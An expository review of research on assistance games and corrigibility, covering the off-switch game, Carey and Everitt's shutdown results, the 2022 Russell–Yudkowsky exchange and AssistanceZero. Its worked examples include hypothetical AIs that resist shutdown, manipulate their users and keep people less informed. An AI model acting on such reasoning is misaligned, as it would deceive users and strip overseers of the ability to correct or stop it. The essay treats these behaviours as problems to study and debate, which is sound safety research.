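Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the person already knows everything relevant that the AI knows. The same is true if the AI can tell her everything it has observed, as in the last column. If instead she can tell the AI everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. This resembles Arbital's argument about an AI that has finished learning, except that here the AI learns all it needs from a single message.

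Between these extremes, a designer who tries to encourage deference by giving the person more information may get less of it. In a variant of the example, the old system comes in two versions, but the person knows only whether her system is old or new. The best plan is for the AI always to ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she also knows the exact version, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other kind, which raises the average to 4/3.

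Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues proved that in some games an AI defers less when it can send more messages, even though these help it share what it knows. There are also games where it defers less when the person can send fewer messages, even though it then knows less about her situation. In both cases the change alters which plans are possible, and the best of them may involve more or fewer questions. So a designer can't assume that letting the AI send more messages will make it defer more, unless it can then communicate everything it has observed.

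Some of these effects occur even if the person doesn't realise that being asked a question is evidence about the AI's information. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so an AI could have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues advise designers to weigh the payoff against the incentive to defer, and they leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

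Their theorems also describe pairs that have found the best joint strategy, which may be too much to expect. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the methods secure at least about 63% of the best joint payoff, and the paper proves that guaranteeing more is computationally intractable.

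A person may also be unable to communicate what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. To build shape A, the person must put the next block at the side. To build shape B, she can put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone and that she is equally likely to make either move when both are good.

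Suppose the robot starts out 70% sure that she wants B, perhaps because seven in ten people do. She actually wants A and puts her block at the side. She would always make that move if she wanted A and would make it half the time if she wanted B, so the probability of A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. The robot still thinks B is more likely and finishes B. It also finishes B if she puts her block on top. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of B, nothing she does can stop it, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot "short-term incorrigible". Their game has no off switch, so the term means that she can't steer the outcome.

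Their remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have shown this by building upwards, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. They prove that, in a limited class of games, the robot can work out what the person wants from a single move interpreted this way.

### Does the disobedience do any harm?

Measured by the person's expected utility, most of these AIs do no harm. They bypass her only when they expect this to benefit her, and their expectations are correct. In the table, the AI that sometimes runs code unasked does at least as well in every row as the one that always asks. Rob's policy gives one Alice in ten a room she doesn't want, but if Rob asked first, the other Alices would lose more from missed rooms than she would gain. The block-building robot is an exception, because it gives B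 to people who want A when a better reading of their moves would have given them A.

Soares and colleagues' conditions make no exception for an AI that avoids shutdown for the person's benefit. Garber and colleagues measure success by the person's payoff, but they still give a reason to worry about such an AI, which is that the payoff function in a model may leave out part of what she cares about.

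Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define this difference precisely. They call an AI shutdown-aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, whether or not she asks. A shutdown-instructable AI shuts down whenever she asks, makes sure that she asks whenever shutdown would be better for her, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would leave her below a neutral level of utility. It leaves her at or above that level on average, and so does a shutdown-aligned AI that also avoids making itself indispensable.

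Carey and Everitt call an AI obstructive if some change in what a person wants, and in how she behaves as a result, would leave her worse off than if the AI had shut down. They consider only changes that don't make her less likely to ask for shutdown when she needs it. A shutdown-aligned AI can still be obstructive, as they show with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot is shutdown-aligned because it works out what she really wants and shuts down when it should. But if she comes to want simply to be obeyed, its behaviour is worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0. They prove that an AI avoids being obstructive under every such change if and only if it obeys her and makes sure she asks for shutdown when she should.

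CIRL aims at shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt prove that it succeeds if four conditions hold:

- the AI knows the person's values from what it has observed;
- the AI controls whether it shuts down;
- the person never asks for shutdown when she would be better off without it;
- apart from her own values, the person bases her decision only on things the AI has also observed.

The third condition rules out the mistaken refusals that made the robot with the cupboards go ahead on its own. Under the first, the AI shuts down because it already knows what she wants, rather than because it is uncertain. Carey and Everitt also prove that a shutdown-aligned AI will follow her actual requests under further conditions, including that it remains unsure whether she would prefer shutdown. An AI that knows her values and everything she has seen can hardly be unsure about that, so the two sets of conditions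 are hard to satisfy together.

In their counterexample to CIRL, a person is equally likely to want any of three things. An AI that leaves her alone and does what she asks gets an expected utility of 2/3. It can also manipulate her into asking for the wrong thing, then correct for the distortion and give her what she wanted. In this model that yields more than 2/3, so a CIRL agent that is confident it knows how the manipulation works will manipulate her. If it is right, she gains slightly. If the manipulation affects her in a different way, the agent makes the wrong choice every time and her expected utility is −2/3, whereas shutting down would have given her 0.

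So whether the same behaviour harms her depends on a fact about her that the agent may have wrong. A proponent who assumes the model is right can point to the small gain, while a critic who wants an off switch in case the model is wrong will point to the possible loss. The obedient AI gets 2/3 either way, so she would give up very little in return for its protection.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues whatever objective the designers choose, but only in ways that keep the AI shutdown-instructable. They prove that it works whenever such a way exists. But the algorithm needs a person's true utility function to check that she asks for shutdown when she should. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could instead build an AI to maximise it.

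## What did Russell and Yudkowsky say to each other in 2022?

In October 2022 Russell and Yudkowsky argued about assistance games in a short written exchange. Scott Alexander had tried to explain the Arbital article on fully updated deference in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Both men commented on his explanation, and he published excerpts from their comments at the end of the post. They were therefore arguing partly about Alexander's wording and examples, which differ in places from Arbital's.

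### Paperclips in people's favourite colour

Alexander reduces the objection to a comic dialogue. People believe they have built an AI that optimises their preferences, but it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its best guess is blue. When they try to shut it down, it resists, because shutdown would mean no paperclips. They argue that it should defer to them because, if they stay in charge, they will fill the universe with good things, many of them in their favourite colour, and the AI cares more about the colour than about the paperclips. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. When they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

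The dialogue has no numbers, but an example with invented ones illustrates the argument. Suppose the AI thinks red, blue and yellow are equally likely to be the right colour for paperclips, and values a universe of paperclips at 100 in the right colour and 0 in the wrong one. If it shuts down, people will produce a universe that it values at 40. Guessing the colour has an expected value of about 33, so the AI prefers shutdown to guessing. But asking about the colour first yields 100 minus 5 for the delay, or 95, so the AI prefers asking to shutdown.

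This AI learns exactly what it set out to learn, but it is wrong about what there was to learn, and asking more questions about colours won't reveal the mistake.

Alexander admits that the example might feel like cheating, because he has assumed a goal that is terrible for people. He defends it by saying that everyone already expected a practical value learner to end up with something other than the real human utility function. The story shows that such an AI doesn't "fail gracefully" by letting people turn it off. He adds that the same applies if the learned function differs from the true one by 1% or even 0.1%, a remark that Russell took up.

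Alexander thought nobody could realistically expect to build a good sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth. A corrigible AI appealed to him because it might give people 10,000 tries, whereas they would get only one if the first AI with a mistaken goal refused to shut down.

### Does anyone know how to build such an AI?

According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI doubted assistance games partly because nobody knew how to build an AI that could play one. Programmers train modern AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some target. Alexander saw no natural place in that process for an instruction to be uncertain about human values. He quoted Yudkowsky's example of a much simpler instruction that nobody could give: maximise staples if snow is purple, and paperclips otherwise. An AI that had really learned this would look at some snow and maximise paperclips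 from then on.

Russell objected that this was true only of AIs based on deep learning. Programmers have long written rule-based systems, and he pointed out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, uses old-fashioned tree search. Future AIs might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly, because this works better or because designers want it for safety.

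Yudkowsky answered "Fair enough" and narrowed his claim. He agreed that people can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in a sharply defined artificial world. He doubted that anyone knew whether this would still hold for a general intelligence, especially one that builds other AIs. He also thought that the known methods could aim a system only at its own sense data, or at features of a world that its programmers fully understand. For example, they could reward a system for what a webcam shows but not for the paperclips beyond the webcam, so a photograph taped over the lens might score as well as a real box of paperclips.

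An assistance game sets a harder target than making paperclips because the AI has to aim at what a person wants, which a camera can't record. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, and reports that it gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That supports Russell, since a machine can evidently play the game without a designer listing the goals one by one. But Minecraft's software completely defines its world, so this is still the kind of environment Yudkowsky had already conceded.

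Chatbots can now follow the instruction about snow too, in the sense that they will say which object to make. But Yudkowsky was asking for a goal that the AI would keep pursuing after it had looked at the snow.

### Does learning values only move the problem up a level?

MIRI's other doubt, according to Alexander, was that nobody would know how to build the system correctly. People don't really have utility functions, so somebody must decide how the AI should interpret what they do. If it looks for signs of reward in the brain, it may conclude that Alexander wants a lot of heroin. If it goes by his behaviour on the day he wrote the post, it may conclude that he likes to write and delete articles while cursing at his keyboard. Designers had hoped to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly at the first attempt, but they must instead get the rules for finding those preferences right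 at the first attempt, which Alexander called kicking the can "up a meta-level".

Russell thought this missed the point. Nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, he wrote, but a programmer can write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. By Alexander's argument, writing the algorithm would also be "just" kicking the can, and computer science would never have made any progress.

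The comparison is good as far as simplicity goes. To find the square root of 49, you can start with a guess of 5 and average it with 49 divided by 5, which gives 7.4. Doing the same with 7.4 gives 7.01. This one-line rule works for numbers that nobody could handle unaided. Yudkowsky accepted the general point. He wrote that a rule which could correctly learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one makes progress towards a sovereign with the right values. But he denied that anybody has such a rule. He wrote that any rule proposed in English would be too vague to mean anything, "or I'll be able to show how it kills you".

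Russell's comparison fails on the matter of proof. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, because the definition of a square root doesn't depend on the algorithm. Nobody has a definition of what people value that could be used to check a value learner in the same way. In practice, the check would be people seeing what the AI is doing and objecting. Unlike a faulty calculator, an AI with a faulty learning rule may have a reason to stop people from acting on their objections.

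Yudkowsky's main reply was that none of this affects shutdown. If the rule learns a utility function that people don't want, learning it from people "doesn't help at all on corrigibility". The AI still does best by extracting whatever information they have and then acting without them. Russell had given a sound defence of learning values instead of writing them down, but Alexander's post was about whether the AI would let people turn it off.

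### Would the AI accept shutdown after all?

Russell thought it would. He told Alexander that the proposal is hard to understand without Bayesian reasoning. The AI begins with a weak prior, P₀(U), which doesn't commit it strongly to any utility function, and gradually converges as it learns. If it could never learn anything more after time t, it could maximise the average utility under its probabilities at that point, Pₜ(U). In general, though, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Russell complained that one of the post's diagrams showed an AI with "absolutely certain and absolutely incorrect knowledge", which he said should never happen.

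Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring before it is certain if it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, or if getting that evidence would lose more expected utility than it would gain. For example, if the paperclip AI is 97% sure of red, another year of research might make it 99% sure. If the research would add 2 to its expected utility but the delay would subtract 5, the AI starts on red paperclips with a 3% doubt that it will never resolve. Because it can predict this, it has a reason to defend itself now.

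Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this point than it sounds. Russell had written that an AI with nothing left to learn could maximise the average. Yudkowsky added that an AI may reach that stage while still unsure, and that it will plan for that stage in advance.

Russell also had a more direct argument, which treats the AI's plan to stay on and learn as another action for people to approve. In the off-switch game, this action is "do nothing, keep observing". Russell argued that the AI will announce any action, including this one, as long as it has some doubt about the human's answer. If it has no doubt that the human would approve, asking first and simply going ahead are worth the same to it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, what's the issue? Without that guarantee, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a train track, it can't be sure people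 will let it continue, so it has a reason to ask them.

This would be a complete answer if people decided by the utility function that the AI is maximising, as the off-switch theorem assumes. In Yudkowsky's version, people lunge for the switch even though the AI's plan scores very well on the AI's function. By that function they are making a mistake, and the AI knows in advance that they will make it.

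### Both answers in one corollary

The paperclip example shows how the two positions are compatible. Staying on is worth 95 to the AI and shutdown is worth 40, so the AI gains 55 by staying on, whether people like red, blue or yellow. Its uncertainty about which colour is right doesn't make it uncertain about the value of staying on.

That is the situation in Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, where waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. The robot's other uncertainties don't matter here, because the only quantity in the game is the utility of the proposed action. The table gives the AI's expected gain over shutdown. In the second row, the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it is sitting on a train track, in which case staying there would reduce utility by 500.

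| What the AI believes about staying on | It stays on without asking | It asks people who judge by its own utility function | It asks people who refuse every plan for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to gain 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 95% likely to gain 55, 5% likely to lose 500 | 27.25 | 52.25 | 0 |

Russell's claims are true of people who judge by the AI's own function. The AI loses nothing by asking them, and it gains 25 when it is worried about the train. Yudkowsky was describing people who refuse every plan for paperclips. If the AI asks them, it loses everything it hoped to gain. They would refuse whether or not a train was coming, so the AI learns nothing about trains from their refusal.

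In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included Russell, drew Yudkowsky's conclusion from Corollary 1. They wrote that if a robot knows exactly what an action is worth and thinks the person might choose badly, "it should take steps to prevent that suboptimality". So Russell was relying on Theorem 1 while Yudkowsky was describing the situation in Corollary 1, and these are consecutive results in the same paper.

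Russell's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, needs an extra assumption to apply outside the model. In the off-switch game, the human and the robot are defined to have the same utility function, so a person who is rational by her own values is also rational by the robot's. If the robot has learned a different function, she may be choosing well for herself and still look to the robot like the toddler in the autonomous car. The theorem gives no protection in that case, which is when an off switch is needed most.

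A footnote in the same paper gives another reason for the AI to listen. Even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may lack a fact that she knows, and so may choose something she knows to be disastrous. The paperclip AI would likewise want to hear about an approaching train, but it could then move off the track and go on making paperclips. Once the AI has the fact, this reason to defer disappears too. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, later proved this and remarked that such an AI could be given sole power to decide.

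### Did the critics misunderstand the proposal?

Russell told Alexander that he found it difficult to respond coherently "because the MIRI argument simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". As he read it, the argument ends with an AI that is 100% certain of a very bad utility function. He wrote that this could happen only if the designers chose a prior under which humans want the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours and every other utility function has zero probability. He thought the argument had little to do with the off switch itself, beyond repeating the point that an AI with a fixed, "known" utility function won't want anyone to switch it off.

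His description fits the dialogue, in which the paperclip AI never considers that people might not want paperclips. If it did, even a very small initial probability could be enough to make it stop. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of one in a thousand that people don't want a universe of paperclips, and expects them to protest 99% of the time if that is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One protest raises the probability to 9%, a second independent protest to 91%, and a third to 99.9%. An AI like this would stop because it had been uncertain, as CHAI's researchers said.

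But Russell was wrong that only a prior excluding the truth could produce the bad result. In this calculation, the result depends as much on the AI's model of humans as on its prior. If the AI expected people to protest as often at plans they would welcome as at plans they would not, its estimate would stay at one in a thousand however often they protested. With a slightly worse human model, its beliefs can even move away from the truth, like those of the AI that took requests for chocolate as evidence of a love of vanilla.

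Designers can also exclude the true utility function by accident. Nobody would write a prior that allows only paperclips, but a designer might well write one with billions of utility functions that all omit something nobody had thought of. Russell's complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of a silly example, but the example illustrates a kind of error that his own colleagues had studied five years earlier, when they gave robots too few features.

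### A goal that is 0.1% off

Russell then considered a case in which the prior does rule out the true utility function but allows one that is 0.1% different. In his example, an AI that maximises this other function gives people at least 99.9% of what they would have got from an AI with the true one. He wrote that this is "probably way better than their own unaided efforts".

Russell's point is that people would be better off if the AI resisted shutdown. That is hard to disagree with, but Alexander had claimed only that the AI would resist. His claim is also true of this AI, because if people could achieve 60% of the best outcome by themselves, an AI that expects to reach 99.9% has every reason to resist.

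Much also depends on how one measures the 0.1%. Russell measured it by what people end up with, which guarantees a good result. Designers would be more likely to know how much of their description was right. An AI might build a space station from a list of a thousand things its crew will need, with one item missing. The list would be 99.9% complete whether that item was curtains or air, but the crew would hardly notice a lack of curtains and would all die without air.

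Yudkowsky didn't dispute Russell's point about small errors, because he expected large ones. He wrote that MIRI's concern covers any rule anybody knows how to state. In his view, an AI that applies such a rule until gathering further evidence is no longer worthwhile will have an average utility function far from true human values, and by maximising it the AI will destroy everything people value. He gives no derivation or worked example in the published excerpts. Russell gives no reason to expect that a prior someone could actually write down would come within 0.1%.

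Yudkowsky argued that even successfully teaching an AI human values would not make it corrigible. He imagined a "Textbook From The Future" containing a simple loss function and a training method that lead an AI to the human utility function. Anyone who followed it exactly would get a sovereign AI with the right values. That AI still wouldn't let people edit its learning rule, though they would have no need to. If the programmers had left out a line of the Textbook's code, the resulting AI would not let them shut it down or add the missing line.

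The missing line is a more persuasive example than the paperclips because it requires only an ordinary programming mistake, not an absurd goal or a strange prior. Programmers want an off switch largely because they make such mistakes.

### Alexander's crux

Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky because both knew far more than he did. He suggested that their disagreement depends on whether an AI's picture of what people want could be "uncorrectably wrong". He thought Russell's arguments all make sense if that is impossible, and Yudkowsky's do if it is possible.

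Whether the AI can correct its model helps determine whether people come to harm, but it doesn't determine whether the AI accepts shutdown. An AI whose model will certainly become accurate eventually still has a reason to stay on and learn, and still expects to do better than people would by themselves, so it may resist an order to shut down today. In that case, Yudkowsky's claim about shutdown is true even though Russell is right that nobody should mind much. A model that can never be corrected may also be only slightly wrong, as in Russell's 0.1% case, so the size and kind of error matter too.

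"Uncorrectably" is ambiguous too. Evidence can't correct the paperclip AI's mistake, because its prior gives the truth a probability of zero, but its programmers could correct it quickly if it let them. Russell was relying on correction by evidence, while corrigibility in MIRI's sense is about correction by programmers, which matters most when evidence fails.

Researchers have since disagreed about how bad the errors are likely to be. Rohin Shah doubted that a slightly wrong human model would easily lead an AI to a utility function that permits murder, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Someone replied that the danger is greater if the AI learns only from what people do in pursuit of their goals. Almost nothing a person does on an ordinary day shows how they would rank distant futures, so small changes in the AI's assumptions could greatly change its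 conclusions about those futures. Shah answered that a realistic system would also learn from what people say, and that they can tell it which futures would be terrible. That seems right for obvious catastrophes, but it helps less with those that nobody thinks to mention.

### Reactions at CHAI

Alexander offered to publish any further replies from the two men. One response came from a doctoral student at CHAI whom Russell was advising. He made clear that he was not speaking for the centre, and placed himself much closer to Yudkowsky than to Russell. He thought an AI with almost any prior and learning rule that people know how to write down would quickly stop being corrigible. He wrote that the approach fails when designers get the prior or the rule wrong, which is very likely and is exactly when they want the AI to listen to them. He wanted solutions that work even when designers get the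 AI "a fair bit wrong".

He also reported that another student had informally surveyed people at CHAI and found that two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. He didn't say how many people took part, so the figure is weak evidence about whose arguments were better, but it is a reason not to treat the exchange as a dispute between two organisations. He estimated that fewer than half of CHAI's researchers focused on the safety of very advanced AI, and that only about a quarter of those worked on CIRL.

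The student added that Russell's views were more nuanced than the excerpts suggest, and that he had thought a lot about how to keep an AI corrigible all the time. Another researcher had talked to Russell about learning human values. As this researcher understood him, Russell accepted that the problem may be hard "in the limit", but thought that cognitive science might keep up with progress in AI. People would then always have a prior good enough for the AIs of the day, even if they never had a perfect one.

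This position is more modest than a proof that the AI will accept shutdown, and it avoids much of Yudkowsky's criticism because no single prior has to be right forever. But each time cognitive scientists improved the prior, somebody would have to replace the old one in the AI. An AI maximising utility under the old prior would have a reason to prevent this, unless its designers had found another way to make it accept the change.

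## Was the idealised model ever meant to be built?

Some proponents describe assistance games as a tool for analysis, or as a statement of what people want from AI, and not as instructions for building a safe machine. If that was always the proposal, the critiques by Carey, by Yudkowsky and on Arbital addressed a design that nobody had proposed. But CHAI's researchers have described the model in different ways since 2016, and Russell's descriptions differ from those of people who did their doctorates there.

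In the earliest description, the abstract of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", the problem of getting a machine to act on the values of the people around it. Defining the problem is a more modest aim than designing a solution. At about the same time, though, Hadfield-Menell was presenting his off-switch robot to an audience as a design.

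### Russell's three principles

Russell made his fullest public case in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates the book's three principles for creating AI systems:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
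3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell's principles are meant to guide designers, not to serve as laws that a machine consults. King (2020), in a university news report on Russell's ideas, described them as informal principles that designers use in development. Russell did want designers to build something with them. Rohin Shah, who reviewed Russell's book in his newsletter in 2019, wrote that Russell saw its technical solution as one of two main differences from earlier popular books on the subject. Russell also hoped to move AI researchers away from the standard model, and he expected the market to help because machines that learn what people want can make a lot of money.

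The publisher's description, reproduced in the College of Europe's library catalogue, promises machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial". A blurb is weak evidence of an author's views, but Russell also writes in his own chapter about building AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence" that are provably beneficial. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, teaches that AI needs a new formulation in which the machine is uncertain about people's objectives.

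At least one critical reader took Russell's *Human Compatible* as a plan for building AI. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner summarised the plan as uncertainty about reward "through some extension of a CIRL-like setup", with scientific knowledge used to allow for human irrationality. He cautioned that he was relying on a non-technical book and might not know Russell's full view.

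### Wrong priors and irrational people

Russell does not seem to have thought of the model only as an idealisation, because he suggested how to build a better prior instead of telling his critics that a badly chosen one was somebody else's problem. According to Shah, Russell advises in the book that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. It might eventually fall back on a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express.

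For example, the robot that woke the baby with a coffee grinder would expand its list of reward functions to include some that account for noise and sleeping babies. This would repair the kind of omission that worried Carey, as long as the robot did it before causing serious harm. Shah thought that in practice the method might need more computation than anyone can provide, and that it was unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time. Russell wanted more research on both problems.

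An expandable prior helps less when an AI's model of the human is wrong, as with the AI that expected vanilla lovers to ask for chocolate 70% of the time. If a chocolate lover asks for chocolate 70% of the time, the hypothesis that they love vanilla fits perfectly, so the AI has no reason to look for a better one. Shah noted that fully updated deference could also be a problem when the human model is wrong, though he wasn't sure whether that was part of the original argument.

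Russell admitted that the human model would be difficult to build. People seldom choose an action by working out what would best satisfy their preferences, because they are usually in the middle of some larger plan. Shah's example is that he was writing a summary of the book without considering whether to become a fireman. People may also enjoy something at the time and remember it differently, so a machine would have to decide which judgement counts. Russell proposed that AI researchers work with psychologists and neuroscientists to reverse-engineer human cognition. He acknowledged that his 2019 proposal depended on a component nobody had, but he intended researchers to finish the work.

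### Promises in the later chapter

Russell's chapter, written in 2020 or later, lists what researchers had proved about assistance games. A robot that solves one has "non-negative value to humans", given certain assumptions about its prior. A robot uncertain about a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let the person switch it off, and "in general, it will defer to human control actions".

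Russell mentions the assumptions behind the result on value but omits the main assumption behind the result on shutdown, that the person is rational. A critic who attacked the general promise of deference was therefore attacking a claim Russell had made.

In the same chapter, Russell accepts Arbital's premise that uncertainty a machine can't resolve averages out into a definite objective. He adds that this averaging is invalid while more evidence might still arrive, so he thinks the main difference between the old and new models is the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. Arbital's objection is about what a machine does when it expects that information to stop being useful.

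Russell hoped that researchers would complete the theory and use it in products such as digital assistants and household robots. They could then agree on "design templates for provably beneficial AI", which would give policymakers something concrete to regulate. He was describing machines that people would build, although he didn't think anyone was ready to build them yet.

### Hadfield-Menell's analytical tool

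In 2020 Shah, Russell and eight others published *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In reward learning, a system learns a reward function from people and then separately learns how to maximise it. An assistant learns and acts as part of the same strategy, so it can chop the onions while it waits to find out which soup a person wants. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues draw on the 2020 paper's formal result that, once a designer has fixed a model of how the human behaves, finding the assistant's best strategy becomes a single-agent planning problem with incomplete information. Methods exist for such problems, but solving them exactly is intractable in general, and the designer still has to supply the human model.

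Hadfield-Menell called assistance games an analytical tool in 2021, and he also told Filan that building them into current systems would do little about existential risk. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would have to track its uncertainty about people's goals much better than existing inference methods could. He thought the theory could help with existential risk mainly by identifying valuable research, especially on estimating uncertainty about utility. It could also help show what a safe interaction with an advanced AI might look like, but it was not "a recipe" for producing one.

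That reason concerns the technology of 2021, and better inference methods would weaken it. Hadfield-Menell also thought designers could easily build the model into near-term systems, and that this would bring other benefits. His position was closer to Russell's than the phrase "analytical tool" suggests.

He also had a broader idea of who is playing the game. He told Filan that in the case that matters for existential risk, the humans are the people specifying goals for future AI systems. There are many of them, their preferences change, and they see only part of the situation, so the game is much messier than CIRL. He gave the example of Facebook, whose software can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. The company has to discover the problem, find a way to measure regret and add it to the software's objective.

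A theorist can study that whole process as an assistance game without assuming that the software itself solves one. But then the analysis doesn't give critics the assurance they were asking for, that a more capable system would let the engineers change its objective.

Filan noticed a tension between this account and the off-switch paper's section on adjusting the robot's uncertainty to make it defer more, which seems to go beyond pure analysis. Hadfield-Menell answered that the section was a precursor to his later work on obedience. He and his co-authors were considering a designer who has to guess how rational the user will be, and he couldn't remember whether they had found it worse to guess too high or too low. Filan reasoned that overestimating the user's rationality is safer because it makes the robot defer more. Hadfield-Menell added that this can also be harmful if the user then makes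 a bad decision.

His answer doesn't really remove the tension, since a result about what designers should guess is advice to designers. A better defence appears elsewhere in the interview, where Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL can help people decide whether a setting calls for a strict off switch, a soft one or none. By a strict switch he seems to have meant one that the robot always obeys. A designer who used the model this way might choose a robot that obeys without calculating anything. Arbital's objection to deference based on uncertainty wouldn't apply to that robot, even though an assistance game helped select it.

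### Shah's "math poetry" and the problem of deep learning

Shah went further than Hadfield-Menell in a short online comment. He compared assistance games to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He wrote that Yudkowsky's idea is English poetry about what we want, that assistance games are "math poetry about what we want", and that neither is a method for building a friendly AI. The discussion probably dates from about 2022, since the comment refers to his 2019 review and a reply cites a research document from December 2021.

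Shah didn't regard assistance games as fundamentally unsafe. He worried that a small error in the human model might cause a catastrophe, but if that had been the only problem, he would still have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games. His main reservation was about how developers are likely to create advanced AI.

Deep learning amounts to a search through possible programs for one that scores well in training. The intelligent part is the program that training finds, which no programmer writes. The theory of assistance games applies only if that program is itself uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour. Training checks only what the program does on the training examples, where many different programs can behave the same way.

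Suppose a developer trains two assistants to ask before deleting files. One asks because it isn't sure whether the owner needs the files. The other has learned that asking earns a high score whenever an instruction contains the word "delete". They behave identically in training, but if the owner later tells them to "clean up" a folder, the second may empty it without asking. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to the second assistant, because it isn't considering what the owner wants.

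This is close to the doubt that Alexander attributed to MIRI in 2022. Shah had raised the underlying issue in his 2019 review, where he said he could imagine developers creating powerful AI through learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs that Russell expected. He later wrote that he would be "pretty excited" about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. So whether the model can serve as a design depends partly on whether advanced AI will have a place for programmers to put it, which Russell expected and Shah did not.

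Lawrence Chan, an intern at CHAI in 2017, was less generous in a retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. His paper had extended the model to people who discover their own preferences by experience, such as whether they like durian. Chan now thinks that models of this kind were too hard to apply to large AI systems and "just not very fruitful" as theory. By 2022, he writes, developers had settled on a cruder method: training a reward model on people's preferences, then training a neural network to score well on it. That method has no human acting alongside the AI and doesn't explicitly account for people's uncertainty about what they want.

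### From the model to a working robot

Researchers have nevertheless built some assistance games. Hadfield-Menell described an early one, inverse reward design, to Filan. In it, the robot treats its designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and takes into account the setting in which she wrote it.

In his example, the designer wants a robot to reach pots of gold in a park, mostly staying on dirt paths and avoiding grass. She writes a reward function that works well there. The robot then goes to Hawaii and encounters lava. Since the park had no lava, any value she gave lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot has good reason to be unsure how bad lava is.

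Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that maximises expected utility may walk in, because for all it knows lava could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. Hadfield-Menell therefore made the robot averse to risk, but his first attempt "totally failed". To fix it, he had to choose a reference point on which all the possible reward functions agreed, and this choice determined what the robot would do when it was very uncertain. He told Filan that a designer who wants a robot to act differently when it doesn't know what to do has to specify what it should do then. The caution therefore came partly from decisions that the assistance game had left to the robot's designer.

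### AssistanceZero

The most ambitious implementation described here is AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, built an assistant for a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

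The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which learned to build little or nothing. Even sensible guesses about the house were often wrong, so early in training the method mainly learned that building loses points. The researchers then separated prediction from action. Their new system trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

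Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two other assistants. One had learned to predict people's building actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other had the same training, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows how each did with a simulated human partner.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
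|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts people's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It could learn from corrections, so if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they found that method hard to apply to the game.

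Their work on the human model supports Russell's view that cognitive science matters, because the assumption of near-rationality described people poorly even in a game with blocks. They tried simulated partners that had learned to maximise reward, roughly as a rational player would. One of these finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The partner they chose combined planning with imitation of recorded players and finished 26%.

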